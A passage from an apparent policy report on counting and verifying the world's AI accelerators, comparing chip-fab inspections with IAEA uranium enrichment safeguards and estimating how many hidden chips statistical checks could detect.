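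The stock has grown a lot since those figures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and that growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at the slower rate from the last quarter of 2025, the stock would have reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and would reach about 53 million by the end of the year.

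Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large data centers had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a higher estimate of the world total, about 44 million. This may be an overestimate, because the 12 million seems to include sites under construction.

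### Checking sales against other records

*Estimates of GPU or equivalent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts 2023 production at around 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's table gives 1.1 million for Nvidia alone and 1.3 million with Google. Both estimates depend on Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The post also includes some evidence from buyers, in the form of estimates that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s.

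A better check would start from physical components. Epoch AI compares the wafers and memory implied by its sales figures with estimates of what suppliers produced. If the sales figures implied more HBM than the world made, at least one of the numbers would be wrong. But the supply figures are also estimates by analysts, who often rely on unnamed people in the industry, so two estimates can agree because they are based on the same rumor.

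Customs records can help show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that these records imply 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a monthly series on global AI-related imports. It treats its data on China's computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

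Customs records also allow a cross-check, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all spent on H100 servers, at about $35,000 per GPU, it would cover roughly 90,000 GPUs. Customs officers usually record a server's value and weight but not how many accelerators it contains, so the mismatch is a good reason to investigate but can't establish how many GPUs were shipped.

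### Reports that companies already file

American export rules require some companies to collect much better data. The most relevant is the foundry due diligence rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centers, and so needs an export license, unless someone they can rely on confirms otherwise. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule is meant to make sure that exporters classify chips correctly and to give the government direct oversight of designers and packagers.

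The bureau divides trusted designers into "approved" and "authorized" ones. It has vetted the approved designers itself, and put large companies such as Nvidia and AMD on the list from the start. Authorized designers have a temporary status while they seek approval. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, foundries have to investigate authorized designers more closely and, since May 2025, send the bureau quarterly reports on them. WilmerHale explains that these duties add to the foundries' existing checks.

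This is a sensible way to look for another case like Sophgo, since an unfamiliar customer is more likely to be a front company. But the reports are nearly useless for counting the world's AI chips, because they don't cover the approved designers that sell most of them.

The rule is still in its transitional phase in early December 2026. Designers that wanted to remain authorized originally had to apply for approval by April 13, 2026, but in April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. Applicants can keep their authorized status for 180 days after applying, so a designer that applies on the last day would remain authorized until late June 2027. Industry had many questions about the original rule, and one part of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) deals only with the rule's foundry provisions.

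A broader rule from the same week in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework, would have put limits on AI chip exports to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced a rule for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The exporter has to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China won't take foundry capacity from American customers who want similar or better chips. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips' performance. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests checking the capacity claim by calculating how much HBM, CoWoS and logic the exports would use. The test requirement is a small precedent for independent testing of finished accelerators,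 but the capacity certification can be no more reliable than the exporter's knowledge of other companies' fabs.

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the bureau's December 2024 rule, which added controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The rule also restricted sales of HBM stacks to China, with a threshold low enough to include every stack then in production. Stacks already inside an accelerator fell under the rules for the accelerator. The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing rules for chipmaking tools.

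A license application is useful to a verifier because it names the product, the quantity and the buyer. But the largest flows in the supply chain, such as HBM going from South Korea to Taiwan, don't need an American license. Export controls are meant to stop particular sales, so they produce the most information about the trade that governments are trying to restrict.

| Record | Who receives it | What it lacks for a world count |
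|---|---|---|
| Foundries' quarterly reports | US Commerce Department | Chips for approved designers, including Nvidia |
| Licenses for HBM and chipmaking tools | Exporting country's government | Sales that need no license |
| Certificates for H200 exports | US Commerce Department | Other chips and other destinations |
| Customs entries | Customs agencies | Number and model of the accelerators |
| Company accounts | The public | Number of chips sold, in most cases |
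| Fab logs and final test results | Nobody outside the companies and their partners | Nothing for declared sites, if the records are true |

### What inspected reporting would add

An inspectorate would first need every company to report in the same format. Foundries, memory makers and packagers could file a monthly declaration that lists their opening and closing stock, what they received, made and scrapped, and what they shipped to whom. One company's shipments are another's receipts, so hiding a false entry would usually require a matching false entry at another company. The declarations would also need standard units. If "GPU" can mean either a die or a package, as in Huang's Blackwell figure, two honest companies could report counts that differ by a factor of two.

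Auditors could then compare the declarations with invoices, purchases of blank wafers and ASML's service records. Visits every few months may be enough at a fab, where an undeclared lot would probably still be in production. Packaging takes weeks, so someone could run a secret batch and ship it between visits. Resident inspectors and cameras would therefore be more useful on packaging lines than in fabs. Cameras could cover the doors, the scrap area and the testers without showing any machine's settings.

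Companies could also commit to their data now and let inspectors check it later. Every day, a fab's computer would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. It would then combine the fingerprints in pairs and repeat this with the results until one was left. The fab would send only this last 32-byte fingerprint to the inspectorate.

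Months later, an inspector could ask to see one entry. If the log had 12,000 entries, the fab would have to reveal only that entry and 14 other fingerprints to let the inspector confirm that the entry was in the original log. The fab should add a secret random number to each entry before taking its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a wafer's yield by trying every possible value until one matched the fingerprint, since a wafer with 63 candidate dies has only 64 possible yields, from 0 to 63.

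Commitments like these prevent a company from rewriting its records after it learns what inspectors plan to check. The company could still enter false numbers from the start, so inspectors would have to open carriers and re-test rejects.

### What the records would reveal to competitors

Competitors and customers who know a fab's yield can work out what each die costs to make. At an illustrative wafer price of $18,000, each usable die costs $333 if the fab gets 54 from the wafer and $400 if it gets 45. A customer who knew the true yield could demand a lower price, and a rival foundry would learn how mature the process was.

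Customer data are at least as sensitive. If AMD saw wafer starts for a new mask set, it would know months before launch that an Nvidia product was coming, and roughly how many Nvidia planned to sell. An inspector who saw a sudden drop in Nvidia's orders could sell the company's shares before the drop became public. An inspectorate would need rules against such trading, much like those for bank supervisors.

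The simplest protection is to publish only totals, after a delay. If the inspectorate published a yearly world total in H100-equivalents six months late, competitors would learn little that Epoch's estimates don't already suggest. But a total does less to hide each company's output when there are few companies. Three companies dominate HBM, so if the inspectorate published their combined output, SK Hynix could subtract its own and learn how many stacks Samsung and Micron had made together. TSMC makes so much of the CoWoS total that the published figure would be close to its own output.

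Cryptography can also keep individual figures from the inspectors. In one method, a fab commits to a number x, such as the good dies from one lot, by publishing

C = gˣhʳ

Here g and h are public numbers, r is a secret random number, and the fab does the arithmetic in a system where nobody can practically work back from C to x. If it multiplies the commitments for two lots, it gets

C₁C₂ = g^(x₁+x₂) h^(r₁+r₂)

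which is a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. The fab can therefore reveal the total for a whole month, and inspectors can confirm that it matches all the separate commitments without seeing any lot's yield. They would still open a few lots at random and compare them with the physical dies. Each opened lot gives away one real yield, so secrecy is never complete, but a few lots reveal much less than the whole log. The fab would also need to prove that no number was negative, since a negative entry could cancel out hidden dies. Standard proofs exist for this.

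These mathematical methods would work best for routine reports. They can't hide what an inspector sees while standing next to a machine, so companies would probably insist on agreed routes and escorts, as nuclear plants do.

### The governments that would have to agree

An inspectorate needs permission from the country where a factory stands, and often also from the owner's home government. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish hosting a factory from being home to the company that owns it, and stress that neither alone gives a government control. Vietnam, for example, hosts four positions in the AI supply chain, including chip packaging and testing, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. As packaging spreads to more countries, inspectors will need permission from more governments like Vietnam's to enter foreign-owned plants.

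Taiwan has the most to lose from a careless agreement. Its chip industry gives other countries a strong reason to care about its security, and detailed plans of its fabs would be useful to China in a war, so Taiwan would want strict limits on what inspectors write down. It would also need a way to take part, since China objects to treaties that treat Taiwan as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

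South Korea would worry most about protecting its memory makers' trade secrets. Samsung and SK Hynix also run memory fabs in China that rely on American chipmaking tools, so South Korea has reason to avoid any arrangement that forces it to choose between the United States and China. It might prefer a neutral inspectorate to more American export rules.

The Netherlands and Japan could contribute a lot without granting access to any chip fabs. ASML could supply its register of machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV lithography, so its sales list could provide a check on ASML's register. Both governments would want to protect their companies' sales to China, but a register is a much smaller burden than an export ban. They would probably worry most that the United States might use the register to demand more bans.

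The United States has most of the chip designers and most of the chips, and it already receives the most data. An accurate world count would therefore mostly measure American computing power. The US government might accept that to get reliable figures on China, but American companies would have to disclose some of what they keep secret about their largest investments.

China's production is small by comparison, and outsiders know very little about it. Huawei accounted for only about 3% of the computing power in the table's last quarter. The United States would learn from an honest Chinese declaration how well its export controls are working. The declaration might also have to include smuggled servers and dies that Chinese companies obtained through front companies.

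### A count run by one side's allies

China would have good reason to distrust a system based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Those governments could understate their own production and share what they learned about Chinese buyers with American export officials. China couldn't check the count from public data, since even Epoch's best estimates leave room for a large hidden stock. The United States would have a similar problem with any figures China supplied about its own fabs.

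Joint inspection would deal with much of this. Teams from both sides could visit each site together, using test equipment that both had examined. To choose a carrier, each side would pick a random number, send the other a fingerprint of it, and keep the number secret until both had sent their fingerprints. The sum of the two numbers would determine which carrier to open, so neither side could steer the choice. But Chinese inspectors would have to enter TSMC's fabs, which the United States and Taiwan have spent years trying to keep out of China's reach. Inspectors from neutral countries could work inside the most sensitive areas instead, and both sides could check the sealed samples they brought out.

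Reciprocal access would mean opening Chinese fabs, memory plants and packaging lines on the same terms. China would reveal more new information than its rivals, because outsiders know little about its small industry but already know roughly how much its rivals' huge one produces. China might therefore ask for more in return, such as fewer export restrictions. The United States could reply that China gains more from confirming the larger total, because most hidden chips, if there were any, would come from the larger industry.

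Shared data would be easier to negotiate than shared access. Both sides could receive the same daily fingerprints and monthly totals at the same time, so neither could give the other an edited version. They could then choose which entries to open together. This protects against later changes but does little about entries that were false from the start, so inspections would still be needed.

A promise about how governments may use the data might matter as much as any of these measures. If declaring smuggled chips led to new sanctions or prosecutions, Chinese companies would leave those chips out, and the starting stock would be undercounted. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove that incentive, though American officials would have to accept that some past violations would go unpunished.

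## How uranium enrichment plants are safeguarded, and how fabs differ

Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants already do much of what chip inspectors would have to do. They visit operating plants with trade secrets to protect, compare the operator's records with what they can weigh and count, and look for undeclared production. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades refining these methods, and some would suit fabs much better than others.

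Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3–5% for power-plant fuel. The plant heats uranium hexafluoride into a gas and feeds it into centrifuges, which spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. Each centrifuge changes the mixture only a little, so the operator pipes many together into a cascade. Enriched "product" comes out at one end and depleted "tails" at the other. The same machines can make weapons material if the operator rearranges the pipes or sends the product through again. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched and treats it as directly usable in a weapon.

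### What the inspectors are looking for

The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* describes three kinds of cheating that inspectors try to detect at a declared plant. The operator could divert declared uranium by removing some of the feed, product or tails. It could enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum. Or it could bring in undeclared feed, enrich it to the normal level and secretly ship out the extra product.

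Bookkeeping is useful mainly for detecting diversion. If an operator processes undeclared feed, neither the feed nor the product enters the books, so the books still balance. An unrecorded wafer in a fab creates the same problem.

Enriching beyond the declared level is the most urgent danger because a large plant could do it quickly. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and a common rule of thumb is that turning natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units. A large commercial plant performs more than 4 million a year, so once the operator had rearranged the cascades, the whole plant could do the work in about half a day.

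### Weighing, sampling and sealing

The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones where inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays inside. An enrichment plant might have one area for shipping and receiving, another for the cascades, and others for laboratory work and waste.

Most of the uranium moves in steel cylinders. A standard product cylinder holds about 2.3 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which at 4.5% enrichment contains about 69 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors weigh cylinders on the operator's scales, which they first test with reference weights they keep under seal. They check many cylinders quickly with radiation detectors and send samples from a few to a laboratory, which can detect much smaller discrepancies. They need both tests because an operator could substitute an empty cylinder for a full one or repeatedly skim a tiny amount from the flow.

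Inspectors take a full inventory once a year and usually return about once a month. All the uranium that enters or leaves is meant to be available for checking, and inspectors aim to check at least 20% of it, chosen at random. If an operator falsified a single cylinder, inspectors would have a 20% chance of picking it, rising to an 89% chance of picking at least one if the operator falsified ten.

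Some plants also use a "mailbox". The operator records each filled cylinder, perhaps within a day, in a file that it can't change afterward, and keeps the cylinder in a set place for an agreed time in case inspectors ask for it. The daily fingerprints of a fab's log would serve the same purpose.

Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure material twice. If the seal on a measured cylinder is intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Cameras where cylinders connect to the cascades can also show an operator attaching an undeclared cylinder, which would not appear in the plant's records.

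Swipe samples provide evidence of what a plant did before inspectors arrived. Two inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton cloths, and a laboratory examines the particles the cloths pick up, each about a thousandth of a millimeter across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal the enrichment level of the uranium it came from. The IAEA has used the method in cascade halls since 1996. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors may swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter, so the laboratory can recognize particles they brought with them.

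### Getting into the cascade hall

Inspectors can't rule out undeclared pipes without seeing the cascades, but centrifuge designs are among the most sensitive secrets in the nuclear industry. An inspector who learned how to build the machines could help another country make a bomb. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreement over access delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

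That project began in November 1980 and brought together six holders of centrifuge technology with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the cascade area at short notice a limited number of times. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the arrangement covers plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. During a visit, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals.

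Inspectors mainly check whether anyone has changed the piping or added valves or places to withdraw gas. They can do this without seeing inside a centrifuge, so operators can lead them along a fixed route that shows the pipes but hides the sensitive equipment. The IAEA allows curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area wouldn't protect the secret well enough. The most sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in storage sealed by both the state and the IAEA.

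The compromise was good enough for inspections to begin, but it had weaknesses. The IAEA has since added swipe samples, gas-flow monitoring and other measures.

Surprise visits would reveal less in a fab than in an enrichment plant. An operator who changes a cascade to make weapons material has to alter pipes or valves, and an inspector may notice the changes. A fab that switches from phone chips to AI chips changes only the masks, so chip inspectors would have to check the wafers and the log.

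### When the error is bigger than a bomb's worth

At the end of each accounting period, the operator compares the uranium that should be in a material balance area with the uranium it can measure there. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end.

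The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7–10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, but 3–12 months if it started with uranium below 20%.

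Material unaccounted for (MUF) at an enrichment plant is almost never exactly zero, because scales and laboratory tests have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipes. The IAEA's standard for enrichment plants is an error of 0.2% (one standard deviation, σ).

Take a plant that processes 6,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year. At 0.711%, the feed contains 42.7 tonnes of uranium-235, and 0.2% of that is 85 kg. The normal error is therefore larger than a significant quantity. If inspectors set their alarm so that an honest plant has a 1% chance of triggering it, it goes off when MUF exceeds 2.33σ, or about 199 kg. The probability that it goes off when 75 kg is really missing is

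P = Φ(75/σ − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is in kilograms. The table applies this to plants of different sizes.

| Natural uranium processed per year | Uranium-235 in the feed | Expected error (σ) | Chance of an alarm if 75 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 7.1 tonnes | 14 kg | over 99% |
| 2,000 tonnes | 14.2 tonnes | 28 kg | 62% |
| 4,000 tonnes | 28.4 tonnes | 57 kg | 16% |
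| 6,000 tonnes | 42.7 tonnes | 85 kg | 7% |

The error reaches one significant quantity at about 5,300 tonnes a year. An operator could exploit it without falsifying any records by taking the uranium and reporting the loss as ordinary material unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF".

The 0.2% figure dates from the 1970s, and good modern equipment may do better. Since 1993 the IAEA has issued and updated target values for individual measurements, according to ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research. Calculating the material balance more often also makes sudden losses easier to detect. In one month the 6,000-tonne plant processes 3.6 tonnes of uranium-235, so σ is only about 7 kg, and a sudden loss of 75 kg would be obvious. But an operator could take 6 kg a month and stay within the measurement error every time. Inspectors therefore add up MUF over many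 periods to look for a trend, though a scale that always reads slightly wrong also produces a trend.

The IAEA therefore supplements the balance with seals and cameras, which make it hard to remove uranium even in amounts too small to show up in the accounts.

### Counting centrifuges in Iran

The closest nuclear precedent for monitoring a chip factory is the monitoring of centrifuge production. Like accelerators, centrifuges can be counted by inspectors and moved to a secret site by their owner. Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the IAEA monitored Iran's production of two key centrifuge parts: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between tubes. In Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, the tubes are aluminum, 40 cm long and 10.5 cm across, and the bellows are a special high-strength steel, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. An IR-1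 performs about 0.8 separative work units a year, so a secret plant would need more than 6,000 of them to make a bomb's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium in a year. The monitoring had to rule out an undeclared stock of parts on that scale.

The IAEA continuously monitored the workshops and production equipment, using seals, cameras and other methods, to verify that Iran made rotor tubes and bellows only for permitted purposes. Iran also had to take the carbon fiber for newer rotors from a designated store that the IAEA monitored. By November 2019 it was using fiber from outside the monitored supply, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, which inferred that Iran had a hidden stock or a secret supplier. Monitoring HBM would likewise depend on having no unmonitored source of stacks.

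The system broke down in stages. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped implementing them altogether, which ended the IAEA's access to centrifuge manufacturing. IAEA cameras kept recording for a few months while Iran held the data, but that arrangement expired on June 24, 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

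An apparent attack on a workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there, and its footage went missing. Iran removed the other three and later let the IAEA install replacements, then announced in January 2022 that it would make rotor tubes and bellows in Esfahan instead, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal.

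The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still see the more than 20,000 centrifuges that Iran had installed at declared plants by June 2025, but they couldn't tell how many others it had made and stored elsewhere. Diplomats have long expected any new deal to start with a complete picture of Iran's program, but The Jerusalem Post reports that some gaps have lasted too long for inspectors to fill completely.

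Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA then lost track of the enriched uranium too. In November it still could not verify the most highly enriched part of the stock, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). In early 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, Israel National News reported. The IAEA calls the uranium gap urgent but does not call it permanent. It has an estimate of the stock from just before the attacks, including 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and can compare it with whatever Iran eventually presents. It has no expected total for centrifuges made after February 2021.

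A break in monitoring at a fab would cause the same problem much faster. At the rate of sales in late 2025, one unmonitored month would leave manufacturers' records as the only evidence of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An HBM count that continued during the gap would still give an upper bound on how many accelerators could have been made from the fab's dies.

### How far the comparison goes

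Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear inspections. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The study focuses on data centers and checks built into chips, but much of the reasoning also applies to fabs. Governments accepted inspectors near very sensitive equipment, and all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centers would be no higher than that of nuclear nonproliferation inspections. The IAEA puts the cost of its additional verification in Iran, including verification of the 2015 deal, at €10.4 million a year, less than a twentieth of the average price of one EUV machine.

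Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear safeguards systems, but the IAEA's earlier system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, most famously in Iraq. A chip inspectorate that watched only declared fabs would repeat that mistake.

Chips are easier to account for than the uranium in an enrichment plant because inspectors can count them. Where nuclear material comes only in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero and investigates any other result. Finished accelerators and whole wafers are items too. Yield, the share of dies that work, adds some uncertainty, but inspectors can reduce it by re-testing rejects. The chip version of MUF should therefore consist of specific dies and packages that a company has to explain.

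Uranium is easier to safeguard than chips partly because it is bulkier. A full product cylinder weighs nearly three tonnes and still contains slightly less than a significant quantity, so stealing one would require a crane. A thousand bare AI dies fit in a briefcase. Uranium also emits radiation that detectors at a gate can pick up, and chips do not.

A definition of dangerous uranium can stay fixed for decades because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics. The 20% line is partly a convention, but any competent laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235. Baker notes that limits on computing power, however, would need updating as better algorithms reduce the amount needed for dangerous AI. If that amount halved every year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 after three years to cover the same capabilities. For the same reason, a number of missing chips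 that seemed harmless at first could later become a serious problem.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so uranium hidden in the 1960s is as dangerous now as it was then. Chips, however, wear out, so a hidden stock of them loses computing power over time. The stock becomes less dangerous only if its chips fail faster than algorithms improve.

Governments own all or part of many enrichment companies, but like fabs, the plants sell their products commercially, can't practically stop for an inventory and have secrets to protect. Product variety matters more in practice than ownership. An enrichment plant makes one substance at a few enrichment levels, while a foundry like TSMC makes thousands of different products, so chip inspectors would have far more to classify and more companies' secrets to protect.

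Enrichment plants and fabs also differ in who would have to accept inspections, which is the more awkward difference politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. It exempts the United States and China as recognized nuclear powers, but they would be the main parties to an agreement on AI chips. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent for them because the two sides inspected each other, including at missile plants under the INF Treaty.

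Fabs also have no equivalent of the swipe sample. Dust from a fab might show that someone had processed silicon there, but making phone chips and making AI chips leave much the same chemicals behind. The useful evidence is in the chip itself, as TechInsights showed when it took apart Huawei's accelerator. Inspectors can often work out who made a chip, but they have to obtain it first, whereas a swipe sample can expose secret enrichment even after the uranium has gone.

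*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can independently check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behavior in advance, and research into the inner workings of models isn't yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is strong against treaties about what AI systems may do, but much weaker against counting chips, which is a physical measurement and in some ways easier than weighing uranium. However, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while the danger from 10,000 accelerators depends on what their owner runs on them.

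## Balancing the counts and finding missing chips

The balance that nuclear inspectors calculate for uranium also works for finished accelerators:

expected stock = opening stock + production − verified destruction

An imaginary industry makes 10 million identical accelerators a year from 200,000 wafers, and another 10 million already exist when monitoring begins. If inspectors watch 100,000 being destroyed during the first year, they should be able to find 19.9 million at the end of it. If they find 19.85 million, 50,000 are missing.

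The answer is only as good as the production figure, so inspectors also need a balance inside the factories.

### Making the components agree

Suppose each accelerator in the imaginary industry has one logic die and six HBM stacks. Inspectors can calculate how many packages the packager started from the supply of either component:

K = (G − X − ΔI) / m

K is the number of packages started and G is the number of good dies made. X is the number of loose dies scrapped, ΔI is the increase in the stock of unused dies, and m is the number of dies in each package. The same formula works for HBM stacks, and the two results should match each other and the packager's own count.

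The table shows an honest year in which inventories stay the same and about 2% of packages fail.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Good items made | 10.2 million | 61.2 million |
| Scrapped in failed packages | 0.2 million | 1.2 million |
| In finished accelerators | 10 million | 60 million |

A real industry makes many products with different numbers of dies and stacks, so inspectors would have to draw up a separate balance for each. They would also compare shipments with receipts, so they would know which two companies to question if the records differed.

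Epoch AI's comparison of chip sales with component supplies is a rough version of this balance. But its estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer shipments in 2025 were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. In the imaginary industry, even a 4% error would amount to 400,000 accelerators.

### How many missing chips matter

To decide whether an error is too large, an inspectorate needs a chip version of the significant quantity. One way to get it is to ask how many chips someone would need for a forbidden training run. If the run takes C operations and lasts t seconds, and each chip performs r useful operations per second, the number of chips is

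N = C / (r × t)

If r is 4 × 10^14, about 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. The table gives the number of chips for other run lengths and limits.

| Length of run | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 180 days | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
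| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 7,900 | 79,000 |

The limits in treaty proposals differ by as much as the columns do. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that ban training above a set limit. The strictest one bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and two others allow up to 10^27. The run length is also partly a guess about how long a cheat would wait. Companies want their models quickly, but a state with a secret cluster might accept a run of a year, so 32,000 is probably too generous for a limit of 10^26.

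Any such number goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. On that trend, work that takes 32,000 chips now would take about 10,700 after one year and 1,200 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

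Chips also get faster. By rated speed, about 3,700 of Nvidia's Rubins can replace 32,000 H100s, and after three years of the same algorithmic trend, about 135 Rubins would be enough. An inspectorate should therefore set the quantity in H100-equivalents and revise it every year. Negotiators may find this hard to accept because each revision would mean more inspections.

### What a 1% error can hide

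Suppose inspectors count the wafers exactly but have to estimate how many accelerators each wafer should yield. They expect 50 per wafer, with a standard error of 1%, or half an accelerator. Over 200,000 wafers, the expected total has a standard error of 100,000 accelerators.

An honest fab will sometimes fall short of the estimate. If inspectors want to accuse an honest fab no more than 5% of the time, they can raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 164,500 accelerators. A fab that hid exactly that many would still escape half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the hidden number has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

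(1.645 + 1.645) × 100,000 ≈ 330,000

This detection threshold is about ten times the significant quantity of 32,000. With the 1% false-alarm rate that the IAEA generally uses, the threshold would be nearly 400,000. If the fab falsely declared one usable die per wafer as scrap, it would hide 200,000 dies, enough for six forbidden runs at once, and would have a 36% chance of avoiding detection.

| Standard error | Detection threshold | Chance of an alarm if 32,000 are hidden | Chance of an alarm if 200,000 are hidden |
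|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330,000 | 9% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 165,000 | 16% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 66,000 | 48% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 33,000 | 94% | over 99% |

Collecting more data would not help much, because chance variation between wafers is already a tiny part of the error. If the number of good dies varied from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five, this would add an uncertainty of only about 2,200 dies to the year's total. Nearly all of the 1% is systematic error, which means the inspectors' expected yield may be wrong by the same amount for every wafer. A fab that steals one die from every wafer, starting on the first day of production, looks exactly like a fab with a slightly worse process.

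Inspectors could check the fab's tester for systematic errors by running dies of known condition through it, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's scales with reference weights.

A fab has exact records of its dies, so inspectors who can see those records don't need to estimate the yield. But that access gives the fab a reason to falsify them. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards, that an operator can adjust to set the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value it wants if nobody verifies them. A fab could do this by recording stolen dies as scrap, and its books would balance exactly.

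The remedy is again to re-test rejects, and the IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the group, D is the number that a cheat would have to falsify to reach the significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every falsified item. If each wafer has 63 candidate dies and the fab declares 51 good, it has 2.4 million rejects a year. If the fab had hidden 200,000 good dies among them, inspectors would need to re-test only 36 rejects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had hidden 32,000, they would need to re-test 225. Those 225 tests are as effective as a yield estimate accurate to 0.1%, which no outsider is likely to have. An inspectorate should therefore focus on re-testing rejects instead of improving yield models.

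The number of tests rises as the significant quantity falls. For a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to re-test about 22,000 rejects to look for only 320 hidden dies. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips works in principle at any threshold, since inspectors follow each chip individually. That seems right for the chips on the list, but the effort needed to check that the list is complete depends heavily on the threshold.

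### Checking the dies against the memory

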